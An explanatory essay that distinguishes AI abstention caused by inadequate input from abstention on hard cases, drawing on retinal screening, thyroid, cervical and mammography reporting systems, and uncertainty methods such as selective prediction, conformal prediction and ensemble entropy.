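# Declining because the input is inadequate and declining because the task is hard

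## What are the two reasons for declining?

An AI system that reads medical images or answers questions can decline to answer in a particular case, for example by showing "no result" or replying that it does not know. Researchers call this abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in the language models behind chatbots, defines it as the refusal to answer a query. The survey also counts partial forms, such as saying it cannot answer and then offering a guess. A system may abstain because the input is too poor to support an answer, or because the case is too difficult even with good input.

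Screening for diabetic retinopathy shows the difference. The disease damages the small blood vessels of the retina in people with diabetes, and clinics look for it by photographing the back of the eye. Suppose a program for grading these photographs declines to grade three of them. The first is so blurred that nobody could make out microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in vessel walls that are an early sign of the disease. The second is sharp and shows a single red dot, which some specialists call a microaneurysm and others a small haemorrhage. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* that this distinction separates mild disease from moderate in an eye with no other findings. The third is also sharp, and an eye specialist would recognise the rare disease it shows, but the program's training data contained no examples of that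 disease.

The blurred photograph is an inadequate input because it lacks information that the answer depends on, so a better input could settle the case. The other two are hard cases, in which the input is adequate but the program still cannot answer reliably. The disputed dot is hard because of inherent ambiguity, as the photograph is as good as it can be and no reader could settle the answer from it. The rare disease is a case of model limitation, since a better model or a human expert could answer from the same photograph.

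Real systems often merge these reasons. *Uncertainty-inspired Open Set Learning for Retinal Anomaly Identification* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that sorts retinal photographs into nine categories and gives each photograph one uncertainty score. Photographs that score above a set threshold go to an ophthalmologist. These included 89.40% of 1,066 low-quality photographs, 86.67% and 82.27% of the photographs in two collections of diseases absent from the training data, and 47.55% of a collection in which familiar diseases appeared at an early stage or with ambiguous features. This is a useful safeguard, since an ordinary classifier would have assigned each of these photographs to one of its nine categories. But every photograph above the threshold gets the same manual check, so a nurse who could retake a blurred photograph while the patient is still in the chair can't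 tell from the score that a retake is needed.

### Two tests

To sort such cases, it helps to ask whether a better input would change the outcome, and whether a better reader, such as an expert or a more capable model, would succeed with the same input.

| Would a better input settle it? | Would a better reader succeed? | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Inadequate input | Repeat the photograph |
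| No | Yes | Model limitation | Pass the photograph to another reader |
| No | No | Inherent ambiguity | Try another kind of examination, or wait and look again |
| Yes | Yes | Both reasons apply | Take whichever remedy costs less |

Clinics routinely apply the better-input test. In *Brachial artery flow-mediated dilation and mean platelet volume*, a study of patients with type 2 diabetes, a photograph was gradable if it was sharp and clear enough for a reader to identify microaneurysms, was adequately and evenly lit, and fully showed the central retina and optic disc. If a technical fault prevented this, staff retook the photograph in the same session. Human graders can also judge image quality separately from disease. In a Liberian screening study, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, two optometrists assessed image quality first and disease second, and a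 senior specialist resolved their disagreements about either.

The better-reader test is harder to run because it requires a better reader. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger language model. A language model writes by predicting the next word or piece of a word. After "Vänern is the largest lake in" there is essentially one right continuation, so a model that is uncertain there lacks a fact. After "Vänern is" many continuations would do, so uncertainty is appropriate. The researchers ran the same text through a small model and a large one. Where only the small model was uncertain, they attributed its uncertainty to a lack of knowledge. Where both were uncertain, they attributed the uncertainty to the text, though they acknowledged that the large model also has gaps in its knowledge.

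That caveat makes the test lopsided. One reader who gets the answer right shows that the case was readable, but a reader who fails shows only that this reader failed. (Confidence, which is what Ahdritz and colleagues measured, is in turn only a stand-in for being right.)

Inherent ambiguity is therefore the hardest label to justify. Disagreement among experts suggests it, but experts disagree for other reasons too. Krause and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three ophthalmologists with a consensus that three retina specialists had reached by discussion, and a specialist then reviewed the 193 mismatches. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms. In 20%, the cause was an artifact, such as a dust spot that looked like a lesion. Only 16% were disagreements over whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. The retina specialists did find cases that the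 grading rules didn't clearly settle, but they resolved many of their own disputes by agreeing on more precise definitions. *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* reports that agreement on severity reached a kappa of 91% after eight consensus meetings, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Some of that improvement probably came from settling on shared conventions rather than from seeing more in the images. Still, a disputed dot should be called inherently ambiguous only if experts continue to disagree after this kind of discussion.

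Ambiguity also depends on what counts as a better input. Krause and colleagues note that diagnosing diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, properly generally requires stereoscopic images or optical coherence tomography (a scan that shows the retina in cross-section). A single flat photograph may leave the diagnosis open however sharp it is. The case is then ambiguous for a clinic that has only a camera, whereas a clinic with a scanner next door is using the wrong input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline, explains that when two classes overlap in the data, the overlap can be seen as the result of a missing feature that would have separated them. Asking whether a better input would settle a case is useful only if somebody could obtain that input.

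Sometimes either remedy works. The program may be unable to read a slightly dark photograph that an experienced clinician can read, and a retake in better light would do just as well. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports on fieldwork at 11 clinics in Thailand where nurses used Google's retinal screening program. The program could label photographs with blurs or dark areas "ungradable", meaning too poor to read for disease, but clinicians differed over which pictures were gradable, depending on their equipment and experience. Under the original protocol, every patient with an ungradable photograph went to an ophthalmologist. The researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed the photograph with the patient's records, which reduced unnecessary travel and missed work. When either remedy would work, "inadequate input" and "model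 limitation" are both accurate reasons for declining. The choice then depends on which remedy is easier, and a retake is much easier before the patient has gone home.

The table also misclassifies some cases that have both problems. If a photograph of the rare disease is blurred, a retake alone won't help because the program never learned the disease, and an expert alone won't help because the photograph is still blurred. Both tests come out "no", so the case looks inherently ambiguous, even though a retake followed by an expert would settle it. Researchers can exclude such cases when they build test sets, but they can still occur with real patients. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (Unlu, 2026) tested whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) can tell why a task is blocked, and gave each blocked task exactly one main obstacle.

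### The same distinction in text

A model may decline a written question because the input is inadequate or because the task is too hard. If a physics problem refers to "the figure below" but no figure is attached, the input is inadequate, and the model should ask for the figure. Another problem may be complete but too difficult for the model. Asking the user for more information would not help then, but a stronger model or a physicist might solve the problem. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) makes a similar distinction for questions about a supplied text, between cases where the model cannot make proper use of the text and cases where the text itself is insufficient.

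*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, includes a case with more at stake. A dog's owner has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark uses the better-input test to separate questions like this from questions with no known answer, because more details would make the dosage question answerable but wouldn't help with the other kind. It also creates examples of missing information by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

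In Unlu's tasks, a small change in wording can change what the agent should do. One group of tasks uses a table of quarterly revenue that lists $120,000 gross and $95,000 net for the second quarter. The agent can answer a request for the second quarter's net revenue. If the request omits the word "net", the agent should ask which figure the user wants. The agent should decline if the user asks for the fourth quarter when the table stops at the third and the rules allow neither outside sources nor follow-up questions. Unlu sorts blocked tasks by the smallest repair that would make them solvable.

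The better-input test can also run automatically. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a method that generates several clarifications of a question, adds each to the original in turn, and has the model answer every version. If the answers change from one clarification to the next, the question was ambiguous. Uncertainty that remains within the clarified versions comes mostly from the model. The method is limited to clarifications a program can guess, which include different readings of a vague question but not missing facts such as the dog's weight.

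On difficulty, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, trained models to signal separately that a problem has no solution and that it is beyond the model's ability. They argue that models often mistake unsolvable problems for ones beyond their ability. Their unsolvable problems contain contradictions, such as a maze in which the researchers have blocked a junction that every route passes through. The maze is missing no information, but no reader can find a way out. It still differs from the disputed red dot, because a good enough reader can establish that no route exists and correctly answer "unsolvable".

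### Causes in the question and causes in the model

Wen and colleagues sort the causes of abstention in language models into the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. They represent these with three functions that range from 0 to 1: *a*(*x*) measures how answerable a question *x* is, *c*(*x*, *y*) measures the model's confidence in its answer *y*, and *h* measures how well the question and answer fit human values. The system declines outright if any of them is 0. Because *a* depends only on the question, replacing the model with a better one can change *c* but not *a*.

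This is close to the division between inadequate input and hard case, but not identical to it. Wen and colleagues file ambiguous and incomplete questions under the query, along with questions that no human or model could possibly answer. This puts inherent ambiguity beside inadequate input and leaves only model limitation under the model. The grouping is reasonable for describing where the cause lies but awkward for choosing the next step, since asking the user for more detail helps with an incomplete question and is useless for an unknowable one. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, separates knowledge that a specific model lacks from knowledge that no human has, as the better-reader test would.

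Older work on classifiers divides the reasons in yet another way. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, which applies when an example is too unlike the training data. The rare disease is a clear case of novelty. Their ambiguity category covers both classes that truly overlap and types of model that are too simple for the task. A program that confuses two diseases it has seen thousands of times would count as a case of ambiguity, even if any specialist could tell them apart.

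Wen and colleagues' scheme is still in use. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with pairs of nearly identical questions. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, and adding "2006" before "film" removes the ambiguity. For missing knowledge, they pair a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with one about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. By the better-reader test, the *Starlight Reverie* question is in the wrong group, because even the most knowledgeable reader could not name the author, and the best reply would point out that the book does not exist.

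### Refusing on grounds of policy or harm

The human-values category is separate from both reasons. Itai and colleagues give the example of a request for a tutorial on picking a front door lock. A model may be able to write one but decline because its developers do not want it to. Neither clearer wording nor a more knowledgeable model would help. Kirichenko and colleagues accordingly leave refusals over policy, safety or copyright out of their benchmark.

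von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, built a classification of refusals on this difference. Their "should not" side includes legal limits and privacy. The "cannot" side includes missing skills and missing information, and the latter heading covers a user who asks for a bug fix without supplying the code as well as an obscure historical fact that was never in the training data. So even a scheme with 16 categories can put an inadequate input and a model limitation under one label. The researchers also gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive. If someone asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model both cannot and should not comply, and either reason alone would be enough.

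There is some evidence that the different kinds of declining share an element inside the model. For each of the three causes, Itai and colleagues measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between questions that call for abstention and matched questions that do not. Adding the difference for one cause to the model's activity while it processed new questions also changed how often it declined for the other causes. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems.

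## How does medicine report a test that gave no answer?

Laboratories and clinics faced this distinction decades before AI systems did. A pathologist may receive a sample with too few cells to examine, or a good sample whose cells look neither clearly healthy nor clearly cancerous. Neither case fits a form that offers only "positive" and "negative". *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (Simel, Feussner and colleagues, 1987) proposed a standard way to report such results and divided them into the three types in its title.

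An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet the minimum criteria for an adequate test. The definitions of intermediate and indeterminate results rely on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with a disease who get a particular result, divided by the share of people without the disease who get the same result. A result with a ratio above 1 makes the disease more likely, and a result with a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. An intermediate result has a ratio higher than that of a negative result but lower than that of a positive one. An indeterminate result has a ratio of about 1, so the doctor knows no more than before.

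If a patient has a 20% chance of disease before the test (odds of 1 to 4), an intermediate result with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43%. An indeterminate result has a ratio of 1, so the chance stays at 20%. The two types overlap, because a ratio of 1 lies between the ratios for a negative and a positive result on any useful test. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) therefore treats indeterminate results as a subset of intermediate ones. Clinicians commonly use "indeterminate" more broadly, for any result where the sample or image was adequate but did not settle the question.

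### Valid and invalid results

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, simplified the scheme by first asking whether the test worked. An inconclusive result is invalid if the feature that the test looks for is missing, obscured or unreliable. For example, a urine culture is invalid if bacteria overgrew the sample because it took too long to reach the laboratory. An inconclusive result is valid if the test worked but the answer is not clearly positive or negative. One of their examples is a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide, a hormone that doctors measure when a breathless patient may have heart failure. They take a level below 167 nanograms per litre to mean no heart failure and a level above 462 to mean heart failure, so a level in between is valid but inconclusive.

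Repeating a test is more likely to help when the first result was invalid than when it was valid but inconclusive. A fresh urine sample will often give a usable culture after an invalid one, but repeating an inconclusive hormone test should give much the same number, apart from measurement error and any change in the patient. In AI terms, an invalid result corresponds to an inadequate input, and a valid but inconclusive result corresponds to a hard case.

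Repeating an invalid test doesn't always help, however. Shinkins and colleagues also count an ultrasound scan as uninterpretable when the appendix is hidden behind the caecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine. The operator did nothing wrong, and a second scan from the same angle will probably fail too. This patient needs a different kind of examination, even though the scan failed because the image was inadequate.

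A failed test may also be evidence about the disease. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of heart ultrasound in which calcium deposits on the aortic valve were related to whether doctors could interpret the image, so an unreadable image in that setting is a clue that the valve is diseased. Stahlmann and colleagues distinguish failures that are unrelated to the disease, failures that depend on the disease, and failures that depend on both the disease and the result the test would otherwise have given. A clinic can treat only the first kind as an accident and simply repeat the test.

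Simel and colleagues put all three of their types of result into one extra row of the results table. Shinkins and colleagues would use that row only for valid inconclusive results and report the invalid ones separately, with their causes. They also warn that leaving out the valid inconclusive results makes a test look more accurate than it is.

### Thyroid samples

Thyroid cytology has one of the most detailed reporting systems. Many adults have nodules, or lumps, in the thyroid, a gland in the neck, and most are harmless. To find the dangerous ones, doctors draw out cells with a fine needle (fine-needle aspiration). A pathologist assigns the sample to one of six categories in the Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology, whose third edition came out in 2023. *Overview of Diagnostic Terminology and Reporting* (Baloch, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) gives a cancer risk and a usual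 next step for each category.

| Category | Average cancer risk (expected range) | Usual next step for adults |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiagnostic | 13% (5–20%) | Repeat the aspiration with ultrasound guidance |
| Benign | 4% (2–7%) | Follow up with examinations and ultrasound |
| Atypia of undetermined significance | 22% (13–30%) | Repeat the aspiration, test the cells' genetic material, remove one lobe of the gland for diagnosis, or keep watch |
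| Follicular neoplasm | 30% (23–34%) | Test the cells' genetic material or remove one lobe for diagnosis |
| Suspicious for malignancy | 74% (67–83%) | Test the cells' genetic material; remove one lobe or nearly the whole gland |
| Malignant | 97% (97–100%) | Remove one lobe or nearly the whole gland |

"Nondiagnostic" covers samples that contain almost no cells or only cyst fluid, and samples spoiled by blood, clotting or drying. "Atypia of undetermined significance" (AUS) means that the pathologist saw abnormal features, but they were not marked enough for a more serious category. A nondiagnostic result is mainly a problem with the sample, so doctors usually take another one. After an AUS result, doctors choose between four responses.

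The risk figures come from nodules that surgeons removed, and surgeons tend to remove the more worrying ones. Baloch and colleagues say that this overestimates the risk, particularly for the nondiagnostic, benign and AUS categories. Dividing the cancers by all sampled nodules underestimates the risk, because it assumes that every nodule left in place is benign. The true risk should lie between the two estimates. For benign samples, long-term follow-up suggests a risk of 1–2%, well below the 4% in the table.

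Even so, a nondiagnostic result is no reason for reassurance. The risk also depends on features the needle didn't capture. It is higher for a solid nodule than for one that is at least half cyst and looks low-risk on ultrasound. Earlier editions advised waiting three months before repeating the test. Manucha, Sharma and Tabbara (2024), in *3rd edition*, a summary for the College of American Pathologists, report that, according to the new edition, there is no compelling evidence for the delay, since an early repeat yields diagnostic material in up to 80% of cases.

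Repeating the aspiration is also an option for AUS, and Baloch and colleagues cite studies in which it resolved the diagnosis. This seems to contradict Shinkins and colleagues, who list thyroid samples with overlapping benign and malignant features among the valid results that a repeat should reproduce. The likely explanation is that a second needle collects different cells, so repeating the aspiration is more like photographing another part of the retina than measuring the same blood sample twice. Some AUS results are ambiguous only because of which cells were on the slide, and a better sample could settle them.

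The third edition is meant to keep the two categories separate. According to Manucha and colleagues, pathologists should not use AUS for a sample whose only problem is low cellularity, drying, blood or clotting. Such a sample belongs under "nondiagnostic" or "benign" unless it contains genuinely abnormal cells. Earlier editions used "nondiagnostic" and "unsatisfactory" interchangeably, but the third keeps only "nondiagnostic", which is slightly broader. It covers every unsatisfactory sample and can also cover a technically satisfactory one whose cells don't represent any specific diagnosis. The patient usually needs another aspiration in either case, so the broader term probably does little harm to treatment, but it makes the category a less exact record of how often sampling failed.

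### Cervical samples

Cervical screening has its own Bethesda system, dating from 1988. According to *Updates in Cervical Cancer Screening Guidelines* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), it was the first to make a statement about the sample's adequacy part of the report. To be adequate, a sample suspended in liquid should contain at least about 5,000 well-preserved squamous cells, the flat cells that line the outer cervix, and a conventional smear should contain 8,000 to 12,000. A sample is unsatisfactory if blood, inflammation or something else obscures more than 75% of the cells. Laboratories can consider a lower threshold of 2,000 cells for women treated for cervical cancer, because their tissue often thins and yields fewer cells.

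The laboratory must also give the reason. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, reproduces the 2001 wording, which includes the instruction "specify reason" after each kind of unsatisfactory result. The current table in MSD Manuals' *Bethesda Classification of Cervical Cytology* keeps that requirement for samples the laboratory rejected without processing and for those it examined but could not evaluate. The reason might be blood, mucus, lubricant, inflammation, a technical fault or too few cells. Knowing it can help whoever takes the next sample. For instance, they can easily use less lubricant, but inflammation may need treatment first.

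*Practice Pearls 7* (Linder 2021, updated December 2024), guidance from ASCCP, a US professional society for cervical screening, explains what to do when a sample is unsatisfactory, as about 2% are. Unless the woman has tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer, she should repeat the screening as soon as convenient and within four months. Earlier advice was to wait at least two months, but ASCCP dropped this minimum because the wait was unnecessary and could harm a woman who already had cancer. If the second sample is also unsatisfactory, the clinic moves on to colposcopy, in which a clinician examines the cervix through a magnifying instrument, rather than repeating the test indefinitely.

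In this system, "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance", or ASC-US, means that the smear was adequate but the result was undecided. Follow-up depends on an HPV test because another smear might well show the same borderline cells. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that a woman with ASC-US and a positive HPV test has a 4.5% immediate risk of severe precancer or cancer, and the guidelines recommend colposcopy. If the HPV test is negative and her screening history is unknown, her five-year risk is about 0.40% and she can return in three years.

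How medicine handles a poor sample depends on what it shows. IARC notes that any sample with abnormal cells counts as satisfactory by definition, but Linder advises clinics not to accept a negative HPV test that accompanied an unsatisfactory sample, and to repeat both tests. This makes sense because abnormal cells in a poor sample show that there is something to investigate, while their absence could just mean that the sample missed them. Similarly, thyroid pathologists don't classify a sparse sample as nondiagnostic if it has abnormal cells.

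### Mammograms

In breast imaging, a single category covers several reasons for not giving an answer. Radiologists report mammograms (breast X-rays) using the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Its categories run from 0 to 6, and 0 means that the assessment is incomplete. *How to improve your breast cancer program*, a guide to an earlier version of BI-RADS, lists what might complete it: more mammographic views, older films for comparison, an ultrasound scan or, less often, magnetic resonance imaging.

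The 2013 edition combined these under the wording "Need Additional Imaging Evaluation and/or Prior Imaging for Comparison". From that phrase alone, a doctor could not tell whether the patient had to come back for another scan or the clinic had to find her old films. The new edition was released on December 1, 2025, according to Radiology Business' *ACR outlines key changes in the new BI-RADS guidelines* (2025). It has one statement for additional imaging and another for prior imaging, a change that the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) links to new federal rules in its comparison of the editions.

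Those rules come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates mammography in the United States. The agency explains in the American College of Radiology's *FDA Responses to Questions* that it had allowed the combined "and/or" statement since August 2003. Amended regulations introduced two statements in September 2024, because some mammograms need a comparison and others need more images. The FDA also says that a BI-RADS code alone does not meet the legal requirement, so the report must contain the words.

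Only one of the two statements has a deadline. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a radiologist who is waiting for old mammograms to issue a follow-up report within 30 calendar days, whether or not the films arrive. They set no such limit when the patient needs more imaging. The original rule required the follow-up report to contain a final assessment, but the FDA's *MQSA Alternative Standard #25* (2024) relaxed this a few weeks after the rules took effect. The follow-up report can now call for additional imaging instead, so a radiologist who never receives the old films doesn't have to make a final assessment without them.

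A missing earlier mammogram is a clear case of inadequate input, like the missing figure in a physics problem. "Additional imaging" is a mixed category. It can mean another X-ray view because tissue overlapped in the first one, or a different kind of examination, such as ultrasound, because the radiologist could see a lump clearly on the mammogram but could not identify it. The regulations partly make up for this ambiguity by requiring the radiologist to state why a final assessment was impossible.

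In *BI-RADS v2025*, a review of the new edition, Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) expect the split to encourage appropriate use of category 0 and make reporting more consistent, but they acknowledge that the new edition's effect on clinical practice remains unclear. They stress that a radiologist who already considers a finding suspicious should assign a suspicious category at once and not use category 0 while waiting for more images. This restriction resembles the rule for cervical samples.

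Researchers often blur these distinctions again when they analyse the results. *Bridging Gaps*, a study of 1,914 women at a mobile mammography centre, classed the 35% who had a BI-RADS 0 result as "inconclusive". *Clinical Factors Associated with Asymptomatic Women Having Inconclusive Screening Mammography Results*, from a medical centre in Taiwan, uses the same word for the 413 of 4,280 women (about 10%) in category 0. The word covers both a woman whose old films were missing and one with a puzzling lump, so a high rate of "inconclusive" results doesn't show whether a centre needs better record-keeping. The problem extends beyond breast imaging, as Shinkins and colleagues found authors in several fields using "uninterpretable", "intermediate" and "indeterminate" interchangeably.

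### What the systems have in common

In all three systems, the person who reads the test states why it gave no answer, and each reason has a recommended next step. The reasons describe the sample, the image or the cells. None of the categories above is for cases that this reader could not interpret but another could, which would be the human counterpart of model limitation.

Bagıs, Can and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Approach to the Thyroid Bethesda Category III (AUS)*, re-examined AUS samples from nodules that surgeons had later removed, and moved 15 to other categories, 13 of them to "benign". They note that pathologists arguably agree least about AUS, and that laboratories have reported using it for between 1% and 22% of samples. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain all of that range. Some AUS results probably reflect the pathologist's caution or experience,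 even though the pathology report attributes the uncertainty to the cells.

This is one reason to limit how often a laboratory can use the category. The thyroid system recommends that AUS make up no more than 10% of aspirations. The third edition also suggests, as a quality check, that a laboratory report no more than three AUS results for each malignant one. The ratio allows for hospitals with many cancer patients, which will probably also see more borderline samples.

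These limits are recommendations, and laboratories do exceed them. Bagıs and colleagues found that their own department had assigned 1,224 of 6,940 samples (17.6%) to AUS or its older equivalent. A laboratory could also meet a limit by moving borderline samples into a neighbouring category, without getting any better at reading them. Checking the AUS rate against later surgical findings would be safer than judging a laboratory on the rate alone.

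Counting the reasons separately can also help locate a problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give figures from a 2022 survey of US laboratories that used two brands of liquid-based cervical test. The median rate of unsatisfactory samples was 1.6% with ThinPrep and 0.3% with SurePath. The median rates of ASC-US were much closer, at 5.4% and 4.7%. The laboratories may have differed in other ways, but this pattern suggests that the preparation method has more effect on whether a sample is readable than on whether its cells look ambiguous. This would be much harder for a laboratory to notice if it recorded only "no answer".

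## Can a confidence score show why a model declines?

Most classifiers that can decline do so by comparing one number with a cut-off, which researchers call selective prediction. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) divides such a system into a predictor, which produces an answer for every case, and a selection function, which determines whether the user receives it. In a typical image classifier, the predictor gives each possible class a probability. The system uses the highest probability as its confidence score and answers only if that score is above the cut-off.

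Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower selective risk if the score ranks the cases well. Developers can set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. To get 80% coverage, for instance, they run the system on a separate set of cases and set the threshold so that the lowest-scoring 20% fall below it.

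A third option is to assign a loss to declining. Suppose that an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and declining has a loss of *c*. If the highest class probability is *p*, the expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*. Declining has a lower loss when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, so the system should decline when *p* is below 1 − *c*. This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces it to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. If *c* is 0.3, the threshold is 0.7. If *c* is 0.5 or more, a system that chooses between two classes should never decline, because its highest probability can't be below 0.5.

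For example, a program might sort ten retinal photographs into "refer" and "don't refer" with confidence scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.89, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.52, and give wrong answers for the photographs scored 0.93, 0.66 and 0.52.

| Threshold | Coverage | Errors among answers | Selective risk | Total cost if declining costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
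| 0.60 | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% | 2.6 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% | 2.4 |

With Chow's threshold of 0.7, which gives the lowest cost here, the program declines three photographs. Suppose the one scoring 0.66 is blurred, the one scoring 0.58 shows a disputed red dot, and the one scoring 0.52 shows a rare disease. Each needs a different next step, but the scores differ only in size, and another blurred photograph could just as easily score 0.52.

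### Near the boundary or far from the training data

A system can give more than a single "no answer" by separating ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. If the training cases are points on a sheet of paper, with a line between the two classes, ambiguous cases lie close to the line and novel ones lie far from all the points. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a separate filter can reject novel cases by comparing them only with the training data, whereas ambiguity rejection needs information from the predictor. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical example in which the filter withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training data.

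Conformal prediction can produce both kinds of rejection in one procedure. As Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explain, the method tries out each possible label on the new case and computes a p-value, which is the share of cases that look at least as strange as the new case would with that label. It keeps every label whose p-value is above an error rate that the user has chosen. With two classes, there are three possible results:

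- If one label remains, the system gives it as the answer.
- If both remain, the system declines for ambiguity.
- If neither remains, the system declines for novelty.

The reason for declining depends partly on the chosen error rate. Suppose that, for one photograph, "refer" has a p-value of 0.08 and "don't refer" has one of 0.03. At an error rate of 5%, only "refer" remains, so the system answers. At 2%, both labels remain, so the system declines the photograph as ambiguous. At 10%, neither remains, so the system declines it as novel.

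A case can be ambiguous or novel whether or not the input is adequate. A missing feature can make a case ambiguous, and Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors as a source of novelty. But a sharp photograph can also be ambiguous, or it can be novel because it shows a rare disease. If a clinic retook every photograph rejected for novelty, it would retake the sharp photograph of the rare disease and get the same picture again.

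### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty can also be divided by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, and collecting more examples of the same kind does not remove it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, attributes it mostly to noisy or incorrect labels, but also to noise in the input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, so more training data or a better model can reduce it.

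de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, connect this division directly to the choice of next step. If an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the model, epistemic uncertainty should be high, and the solution is to ask a human. If the object is not visible in the picture, aleatoric uncertainty should be high, and the solution is to take a new picture.

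The first half of this advice works better than the second. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given kind of input, so it covers both the blurred photograph and the disputed dot. Even if we could separate the two kinds of uncertainty perfectly, we could identify only the model's limitations, and inadequate input and inherent ambiguity would still be grouped together.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that selective prediction does not need to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They treat aleatoric uncertainty as the expected error of the best possible predictor, and epistemic uncertainty as the extra error of the actual model. Suppose the best possible predictor and the program are both wrong on 30% of photographs like the disputed dot. On photographs of the rare disease, the best predictor is never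 wrong, but the program is wrong 30% of the time. The total is 30% in both cases, and developers minimise selective risk by putting a threshold on the total. If they also want to limit the avoidable part of the error, the best score gives more weight to epistemic uncertainty, but it is still a single number. A better confidence score would therefore not show why the model declined, because the best score for this purpose adds the two kinds of uncertainty together.

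### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

To estimate the two parts separately, developers often use an ensemble, a group of models that they train separately for the same task. The estimate relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For two classes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. The total uncertainty then splits as follows:

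entropy of the mean prediction = mean entropy of the members + mutual information.

The mean entropy of the members is the aleatoric estimate, because it measures how unsure each model is on its own. The mutual information is the epistemic estimate and measures how much the models disagree with one another. Two ensembles can have the same mean prediction and split in opposite ways:

| Members' probabilities of disease | Mean | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
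|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half at 0.01, half at 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

In the second row, each member is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so disagreement between members accounts for the rest of the total uncertainty. A confidence score based on the mean would be 0.5 in both rows, so the split adds information. But de Jong and colleagues point out that the two parts limit each other. Their sum can't exceed 1 bit in this example, so when the aleatoric estimate reaches its maximum, the epistemic estimate has to be zero. A badly blurred photograph of an unfamiliar disease can't have a high value for both, although it has both problems.

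### Familiar and unfamiliar blur

Two ensembles might receive the same photograph, which is too blurred for anyone to find a lesion. The first ensemble's training data included many photographs with this kind of blur, half of them from diseased eyes. Nothing visible separated the diseased eyes from the healthy ones, so each member learned to give such photographs a probability of disease of about 0.5. Because the members agree, the formula classes the uncertainty as aleatoric.

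The second ensemble's training data contained only sharp photographs, so its members have not learned how to treat blur and their outputs may differ widely. One may respond to a dark smear as it would to a lesion and give 0.99, while another gives 0.01. The formula now classes nearly all the uncertainty as epistemic. This classification differs from the first ensemble's because the training data differ, but the photograph is equally inadequate in both cases and the clinic should retake it in both.

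The usual remedy for epistemic uncertainty is to collect more training data. If the developers of the second ensemble retrain it on thousands of blurred photographs, its members will probably come to agree on 0.5. The epistemic estimate will fall and the aleatoric one will rise, but the photograph will be just as unreadable.

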